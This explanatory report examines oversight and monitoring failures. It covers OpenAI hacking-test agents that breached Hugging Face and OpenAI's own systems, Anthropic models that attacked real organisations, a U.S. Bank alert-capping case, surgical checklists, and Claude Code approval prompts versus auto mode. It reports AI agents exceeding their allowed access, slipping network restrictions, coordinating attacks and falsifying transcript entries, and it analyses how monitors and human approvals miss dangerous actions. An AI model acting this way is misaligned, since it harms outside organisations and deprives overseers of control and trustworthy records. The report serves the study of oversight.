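OpenAI brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents on the message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Despite this activity, OpenAI's timeline contains no alert between 5 July and 19 July.

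Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the incident with OpenAI's own tests.

The discovery came from an alert about the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the shared service. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account.

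On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own investigation, which had also revealed the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI established the connection nine days after the breach began, with the help of evidence Hugging Face had collected.

METR did not assess any of this. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation was outside the agreed scope, and METR did not see the technical report before publication. The account of who received which alert comes from OpenAI alone. Much of it is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more credible, but no independent party has checked it for omissions.

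### Pausing unless staff can clear the alert

OpenAI's monitors now page security and research staff, and the most severe alerts do so at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

The March system allowed 30 minutes to get a serious case to a reviewer, whereas the new rule limits the time for deciding whether to stop the run. On 27 June the run continued because nobody concluded that it had to stop. Under the new rule, such a run should stop unless somebody can show that the alarm was mistaken. When the evidence is unclear, the company therefore loses some research time instead of exposing other organisations to further risk.

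The rule might well have prevented the breach if it had been applied to the June alert. The port sweep was real, so the responders could not have shown that the alert was false, and a pause would have come two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But this assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert as severe. It might have given a network probe during a hacking test a lower rating, and it was still developing its severity levels when it published the report.

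Responders could agree that an agent had probed the network and still dismiss the alert as false, because hacking agents are expected to probe. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to specify which actions require a pause regardless of the test's purpose. It plans to define triggers for escalation, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and to clarify who may stop a run and who may approve its restart.

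A rule that makes pausing the default can become less effective if most alerts are false. Stopping a large training run is expensive, and staff who have cleared dozens of harmless alerts may start to clear the next one from habit, much as Marsh might approve a queue of mostly good summaries. Still, the rule makes records easier to audit. If OpenAI logs the time of each page and pause and the evidence for each clearance, an auditor can search for runs that continued for more than half an hour without a stated reason, and compare the stated reasons with what the agents did.

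The rule also does not help if nobody responds to the alert. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end tests automatically when staff do not respond within a short time.

The company has also extended the monitoring, which it now requires for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It requires monitoring of its more powerful Astra-class models whenever they can use tools.

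### A claim made in hindsight

OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often described their actions in plain words. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI also tested a separate system, which checks single commands before agents execute them, on records from the incident. It found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

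But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident. For its retrospective reviews, it used what it had learned to improve the monitor's recall on the types of behaviour that had occurred. It does not say how much of that improvement is in the monitor it now runs, and agents may behave differently in the next incident. Neither of OpenAI's August accounts gives the number of harmless runs that the same monitor would have flagged, so the monitor's precision is also unclear.

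Paging staff earlier would have helped only if they had acted on the page. OpenAI had one alert two weeks before the breach and another six days before it, and staff investigated both. A third alert on 9 or 10 July might have made the difference, particularly if it had included the agents' statements about attacking outsiders, but staff might also have responded as they did to the June alert.

The records such a monitor reads may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, and its own AI classifier missed some of the falsification. The falsification it found was small in scale and consisted of obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use records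 that differ from the transcripts METR received.

Protection against tampering therefore matters more here than for the insurer, whose model has no access to the review log. However, METR found that the agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they did not expect the test's automatic scorer to read them. This is a reason to monitor their reasoning too, at least while agents believe that nobody checks it. When METR's team had to review about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

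### The alert of 20 September

An incident in September was an early test of the new arrangements. An agent in a training run was searching for information about the writer of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. In July, the alert that led to the agents' discovery came eleven days after they regained internet access.

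According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the pause-unless-cleared rule applied to the alert, this delay was about five times the limit.

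A log of this incident could have accurately shown that an alert was sent promptly and that a person acknowledged it, even while the agent's run continued. The automatic shutdown may have contributed to the delay, because a reviewer who believes that software is about to stop a run has less reason to stop it. It would help the person who acknowledges an alert to see whether the run is still active, and auditors need the log to record when the run ended.

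Afterwards, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access. The agent had obtained little of value, so OpenAI learned with little harm that the shutdown did not work.

### What Anthropic found in its old logs

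OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had left the connection open.

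Anthropic found the breaches itself, working with Irregular. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. In one incident, however, the security systems of a public software registry had automatically removed a malicious package that a model had uploaded. The package had been available for about an hour, and 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

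The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's logs for up to about three and a half months. Someone may have reviewed the logs earlier, since Anthropic does not say that nobody had, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July search. Anthropic admits that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

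A more careful reader would have had a good chance of recognising the worst case. In all four test runs that attacked the same organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and it carried on. But those runs were hard to find, because only six of the 141,006 runs reviewed were involved in the three incidents. Anthropic would have had to read a random sample of about 55,000 runs, or 39 percent of the total, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the six. A search for signs of internet access found them in two days, but Anthropic ran it only after it had learned from another company's breach what to look for.

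## Checks that became targets in a bank and in operating theatres

Anthropic learned what its old logs contained only when it searched them. U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States in 2018, knew much more about the gaps in its monitoring. For about five years, its staff measured how much suspicious activity its money-laundering alerts missed, but the bank stopped because the results were bad. The bank's problem was that some suspicious activity never reached a reviewer. Hospitals that adopted surgical safety checklists were supposed to use them for every operation, but their records of doing so may not be accurate. Neither case involves AI, but investigators and researchers have had years to document both.

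### Alerts cut to fit the staff

American banks must report transactions that they have reason to suspect are illegal, or that have no apparent lawful purpose. They file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Software flags unusual transactions, investigators examine the alerts, and the bank files a SAR if the investigators find no reasonable explanation.

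The most detailed account of what went wrong is the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Bancorp* (2018), an agreement in which the bank's parent company admitted a statement of facts and prosecutors deferred criminal charges for two years. From 2004 the bank monitored transactions with a program called SearchSpace. One part scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts, rather than one for every score above a chosen level of risk. The bank cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although it was growing. Another part ran 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six that produced the most.

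Because the number of alerts was fixed, it did not measure the amount of suspicious activity. If that activity had doubled, the score needed to trigger an alert would have risen, but investigators would still have received 500 alerts, and a control chart of the monthly count would have stayed flat.

The limits depended on how many investigators the bank employed, which for much of the period was 25 to 30. The bank acknowledged this as a risk in an internal document as early as 2005. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, for their wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the rules also could not flag an account again for 90 days after it triggered an alert, however suspicious it looked. A limited review of three rules concluded that this had suppressed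 about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

A new head of anti-money-laundering work joined the bank in 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed monthly cap. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with score thresholds chosen to give roughly the same result, and the monthly count then stayed between 380 and 610. An auditor who checked only whether the cap was gone would have missed that the thresholds had a similar effect.

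### Testing just below the threshold

A limit on alerts is defensible if the transactions below it are mostly harmless. A bank can test this by having investigators review a sample of transactions that narrowly missed becoming alerts, as if they were alerts, and counting how many lead to a suspicious activity report. If many do, the bank should lower the threshold and investigate more. U.S. Bank ran such tests on several of its rules from at least 2007, and a consultant later ran a similar one.

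| Test | Sample | Share found suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bank staff, results to October 2009 | 47 items | 17 led to a SAR (36 percent) |
| Bank staff, year to November 2011 | Four rules | Averages of 30 to 80 percent, according to an internal message |
| Outside consultant, about 2014 | 68 accounts flagged in 2013 but below the limits | 26 had no reasonable explanation (38 percent) |

The 2009 memo gave its own result as 26 percent, apparently an arithmetic error. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50 percent for the year to November 2011.

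These rates are very high for cases that nobody would normally have examined, but the samples came from just below a limit, so they don't show the rate for all the cases the bank ignored. A SAR records a suspicion and does not prove a crime.

Staff who set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. In December 2009 the officer then in charge of anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should be generating more alerts, given the test results. He asked for a meeting about staffing, got no answer, and sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

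In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers the tests found would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed the threshold. The argument also ignored how long the bank would take to notice these customers. According to the admitted facts, the main reason for stopping was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out partly because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask to read them.

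The bank's validation of SearchSpace was also a formality, and both people involved understood this. The OCC had recommended an independent validation, but as late as 2013 the system's manager wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to acknowledge having reviewed it, while assuring him that he was not claiming to validate anything. The manager wrote that outside auditors would cost tens of thousands of dollars and that, until the regulator insisted on them, "you are sufficient".

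The bank's main motive was to save money, so Goodhart's law only partly explains the case. But a queue that staff regularly clear also looks like a working control, and it is easier to keep a queue short by sending it fewer cases than by hiring people to work through them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the federal prosecutor accused the bank of imposing the caps to create the appearance that its program was operating properly.

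### The penalties and the second look

An OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found evidence of the alert limits in early 2014. The bank then hired outside lawyers to investigate, and later re-examined old transactions under a 2015 OCC order. The re-examination produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs, covering about $719 million. Roughly 9 percent of the new alerts led to a SAR, far below the rates in the earlier tests. A lower rate would be expected if transactions further from the threshold were less often suspicious, but the re-examination also covered failings other than the alert limits.

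FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late SARs, covering more than $318 million, to the suppressed alerts. Another 431 concerned transfers the bank had handled for a large money transfer company, and 162 concerned high-risk customers. Each part of the exercise covered only about six months of practices that had lasted for years, so the full number of missed reports was probably much larger. However, a bank that has just been caught has good reason to file reports in doubtful cases.

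The penalties came in February 2018. The Justice Department's $528 million included $75 million that the OCC (2018) had imposed. FinCEN imposed a penalty of $185 million, but only $70 million of it was new money. With a further action by the Federal Reserve, the total was $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's memo *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000. By the settlement, the bank employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

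### Surgical checklists under study

In 2008 the World Health Organization published guidelines for safe surgery, which led to a 19-item checklist. The operating team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics and a count of sponges and needles.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before it was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. The researchers did not assign the checklist at random, because staff in the same hospital would have picked up the new habits from one another.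 Some of the improvement might therefore have had other causes, including the Hawthorne effect, the tendency to work better when observed. The main results were the same whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but staff at every hospital knew they were in a study.

Haynes and colleagues also checked whether patients received six safety measures. The share who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent, so even in a closely supervised study more than four in ten patients missed at least one. At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent although no patient received all six measures either before or after. But that hospital had greatly increased its proper use of antibiotics and its sponge counts. At another, the share who received all six stayed at about 94 percent, and complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. A few hundred patients per hospital are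 too few to explain these differences, but the results suggest that the number of completed steps is a poor guide to the benefit.

### Surgical checklists under public reporting

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided for each operation whether the team had completed the checklist. Across the province, hospitals reported using it in 92 percent of operations between April and June 2010 and in at least 98 percent from then on.

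Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after each one introduced the checklist. The first three-month period ended three months before the introduction, and the second three-month period began three months after it.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
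| Setting | Eight hospitals that joined a study | 101 hospitals in one province |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The two rows of death rates are not directly comparable, because most of the Ontario operations were day surgery and the Ontario study also counted deaths after discharge. Still, deaths in Ontario clearly did not fall by nearly half, as they had in the earlier study.

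Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, replied in an editorial in the same journal. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports his main objection, that hospitals had probably not used the checklist as often as they reported. If so, the study measured the effect of claiming to use a checklist. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result and note that the province required no formal team training before public reporting began.

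Direct observation elsewhere makes Leape's objection plausible. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. Hospitals in Colorado described checklists as standard practice, although a statewide survey found their use inconsistent. Trained observers then recorded 854 operations in ten of these hospitals, and Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) reported the shortfall in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. A separate audit using audio recordings found that teams carried out the checklist accurately 73.6 percent of the time, compared with a previously reported compliance rate of 97.6 percent.

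Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there fell by 77 percent among patients with a complete checklist and did not fall among the others. Teams may be least likely to finish the checklist in an emergency, when patients are most likely to die anyway, and Urbach and colleagues think such selection probably explains much of the difference.

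Ontario's result may have explanations other than false ticks. The original effect may have been exaggerated, since hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, found mixed results. The checklist may also have had a modest benefit that the Ontario study could not confirm. The estimated odds of death fell by 9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. If the estimated change was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

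It is also unclear whether public reporting spoiled a check that had previously worked. Hospitals that adopted the checklist before April 2010, when they did not yet have to publish figures, did no better than those that adopted it later. Some of the early adopters may have been preparing for the requirement, which would weaken the comparison. The safest conclusion is that a reported completion rate of 98 percent was, on its own, poor evidence that patients were safer.

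### Effort on the record and effort on the case

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), give an economic explanation for why records and reviews can come apart. A worker divides effort between two tasks, here t₁ for making log entries and t₂ for examining files. The employer sees an imperfect measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and pays

w = s + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂,

where s is a fixed salary and each α is the reward for one more unit of measured output. Suppose an hour is equally tiring on either task, so that only total effort matters to the worker. Then someone who cares only about pay will work on both tasks only if both earn the same. If the employer can't measure examination, α₂ is zero, and any reward for entries draws effort away from it.

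Suppose Marsh, the reviewer at the insurer, has 480 minutes a day and more flagged summaries than she can finish. One in four of the summaries is bad. Writing a log entry takes one minute, and examining the file first takes nine more. She notices every error in the files she examines.

| How Marsh spends the day | Log entries | Files examined | Bad summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every file she signs off | 48 | 48 | 12 |
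| Examines files for half the day, then only signs | 264 | 24 | 6 |
| Only signs | 480 | 0 | 0 |

Marsh also takes some pride in her work, and each proper review is worth $5 to her. On a fixed salary, she examines every file. If the insurer pays her $1 an entry, spending ten minutes on a proper review is worth $6 to her, but signing ten entries without examining the files takes the same time and earns her $10. She therefore stops examining files. The log grows from 48 entries to 480, which a manager could easily mistake for a tenfold rise in productivity, while the number of errors she catches falls from 12 to zero.

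The insurer could add a bonus for each bad summary she catches. She finds one in every four files, so the bonus would have to exceed $16 to make examining them worthwhile. If only one in 100 flagged summaries were bad, it would have to exceed $400. The insurer would also need planted errors, or some other way to know which summaries were bad.

Holmström and Milgrom instead suggested weakening the reward for the task that is easy to measure. In the example, Marsh examines every file as long as the payment is below about 56 cents an entry. They used this reasoning to explain why many employers pay fixed salaries even when they could measure part of the job, and discussed the objection that teachers paid by test scores would neglect whatever the tests leave out. Real reviewers seldom get a dollar per entry, and they don't change their behaviour so abruptly, but a daily quota or a manager's complaint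 about the backlog can have a similar effect.

The argument fails if making the record helps with the examination. Rewarding written reasons like Marsh's note about page 41 would encourage her to read the file. The surgical checklist works the same way, since a team that asks aloud about antibiotics has largely done the check. But Ontario published a coordinator's judgment that the team had completed the list, which a coordinator can record with a tick.

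### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern and Power

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

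The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made a stronger claim in the 1970s. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Strathern's sentence applies to Marsh's 480 log entries, which no longer indicate reviews. Campbell's claim also applies to the 48 files that she used to examine and now does not, so the organisation has lost those reviews as well as a reliable log.

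Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, extended the argument from single measures to whole institutions in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors can rarely inspect an activity directly, so they inspect the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to inspect, and an audit can then reassure everyone while revealing little about the activity. U.S. Bank's signed validation fits this account closely, and the regulator's part in the case fits it less closely. During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents containing monthly alert targets and results of the tests below the threshold. OCC examiners warned the bank against basing its monitoring on staffing, but the limits remained until 2014. The bank's officials had also concealed the reason for the limits, so Power's account explains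 only part of the failure.

### The value of a record that nobody acted on

Mandatory records can still help to hold particular people responsible, because someone who signs cannot easily claim that someone else made the decision. The memos of 2009 and 2010 showed that U.S. Bank's compliance managers knew about the staff shortage and its consequences. Where the bank kept poor records, investigators had less evidence. It took no minutes of the meetings at which it cut the monthly number of alerts, and it had no written procedure for choosing which wire-transfer alerts to investigate until the OCC asked for one in 2014.

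Records also let people re-examine cases later. From 2009, employees in the bank's branches filled in forms about suspicious money transfers by people who were not customers, but the anti-money-laundering department did not investigate these referrals until June 2013. The referrals had accomplished nothing as checks, but the consultant later reviewed a sample and concluded that the bank should have filed about 77 more SARs between June 2009 and December 2011. The larger re-examination was also possible only because the bank still had its old transaction data.

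In both cases the most informative records were kept for another purpose. The bank's staff wrote more honestly in internal emails than in minutes. In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues tested the checklist with administrative health data, which hospitals had not compiled to show that they used the checklist. An insurer could likewise compare Marsh's approvals with the document system's record of which pages she opened. The average time per case has similarly become evidence in disputes over health insurers' reviews.

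## Approval prompts in coding agents

A reported completion rate of 98 percent was poor evidence that surgical teams in Ontario had made their checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similarly high rate for the company's coding agent, with users approving 97 percent of its requests for permission to act. In a test Anthropic commissioned from an outside vendor, people stopped about one in seven dangerous requests. Anthropic published that result while replacing the requests with an automatic check, so both the result and the comparison with the automatic check need scrutiny.

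### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its original default setting, Claude Code paused before such an action and showed the user a permission prompt. The user could approve the action, reject it, or tell the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind. A developer who asks the agent to clean up a folder of old test files might get one prompt to run a script and another to delete forty files.

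An answer to an approval prompt is in one respect better evidence than an entry in Marsh's review log at the insurer, because the agent waits for the answer and a rejection stops the action. But an approval, like Marsh's entry, does not show that the person read the command or understood its effects.

Approval prompts can be hard to understand. Most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports examined in that paper. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

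Approvals are also useless to an auditor unless someone records them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20 percent said they logged or audited the agents' actions.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of approval prompts. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97 percent. The company does not explain the rise, and the two figures may cover different users. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work.

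Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. The 97 percent therefore covers only the requests that still reached a person.

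Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate cannot show it. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, c the catch rate, and w the share of good requests that users reject. The expected share of rejections is then

r = bc + (1 − b)w.

With r at 3 percent, very different reviewers fit the equation. Each row below describes 10,000 requests with an approval rate of 97 percent.

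| Bad requests | Catch rate | Good requests rejected | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 290 | 0 |
| 10 | 0% | 300 | 10 |
| 300 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 15% | 0 | 1,700 |

When bad requests are rare, the share that reviewers catch hardly affects the approval rate. If ten of 10,000 requests are bad, stopping all of them rather than none lowers the rate by a tenth of a percentage point. The rate then mostly reflects how often users turn down harmless actions, perhaps because they have changed their minds. It does mean that at most 3 percent of all requests can have been both bad and stopped.

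The same equation applies to plans. Users rejected 39 percent of them, so they don't approve everything, and they may well read plans more closely than commands. But a plan is probably unwanted far more often than a command is dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent). Only 34 percent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding in a plan written in ordinary sentences is also easier to recognise than a dangerous command.

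### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment measured the catch rate directly by planting an error. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

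Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, its automatic check. In the design Anthropic described in March, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. The second model blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorised, and the agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns control to the user.

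The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked it in 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and that testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The number of commands stopped by both, and the number stopped by neither, can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
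|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The table also shows that testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 14.6 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six (5.2 percent) of the 116 it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated, testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116. A person who reviews only the commands that an automated check has allowed may therefore add less protection than their overall catch rate suggests.

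Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is that people stop reading after 50 harmless requests. However, if the vendor didn't choose the moment of the swap at random, the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the moment or how many testers had reached 50 prompts.

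### Whether the result applies to ordinary work

Who published the 13.6 percent result and how closely the sessions resembled real work matter more than sampling error. For a sample of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs only from about 11.5 to 15.7 percent.

Anthropic announced the figures on 7 August 2026, along with its decision to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August. It had an interest in a low figure for people and a high one for the check. Anthropic recorded the testers' answers, which helps, but the announcement does not include the list of commands, so readers cannot judge how easy the danger was to recognise.

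The testers had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and the environment existed only for the study. That probably made them less careful. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82 percent of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Knowing they were being observed may also have made the testers more attentive than usual (the Hawthorne effect). The low stakes probably had the larger effect, since the testers had no reason to think that their approvals were what mattered.

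Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads one prompt in seven. The difference matters to an employer, which could assign risky work to the careful readers in the first case but would have to cut the number of prompts in the second. Most developers probably meet dangerous commands far less often than once per session, so they have even less reason than the testers to expect one.

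The comparison with auto mode is also weak because the check's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate, which Anthropic does not give for the experiment. In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by its employees. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, auto mode would at these rates block about nine of them and 40 harmless ones, so only about 18 percent of blocked actions would be dangerous. That is tolerable when a wrongful block just makes the agent try another route, but it would make a poor queue for Marsh.

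A clearly dangerous command is also an easy case for an automatic check. The March account describes a harder set of 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Asking an agent to clean up a pull request, for example, does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them at the time, so people working on their own projects do stop some dangerous requests.

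Anthropic's conclusion in March was more cautious than the August headline: it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment supports the claim that auto mode beats testers clicking through prompts in an artificial project. Auto mode has not been tested against an engineer who is about to change a live database.

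### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as severe as damage to a production system, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level tested.

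This evidence comes from real work, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, a million sessions of each kind would include 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 in auto mode, reversing the ranking. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions graded.

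Users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm even if manual review works better. The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode sessions tend to be longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

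A person did not necessarily approve every harmful action in a manual session, because many users had rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt. Anthropic does not say how many of the harmful actions ran this way, so the 6.3 percent may partly reflect missing prompts rather than careless approvals.

### Independent evidence on prompts

The software developer Simon Willison was an early outside commentator on auto mode, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's. He accepts that constant requests wear people down and that auto mode is better, but points out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. His main doubt concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks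 succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

The study closest to replicating the human half of the experiment found a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones. Most let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only about one in five let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

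Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, and the session ended long before the fiftieth prompt. Overstepping a request is also a milder fault than running a dangerous command. The study suggests that people's catch rates depend heavily on what the prompt shows and how often something is wrong, but it doesn't refute the 13.6 percent figure.

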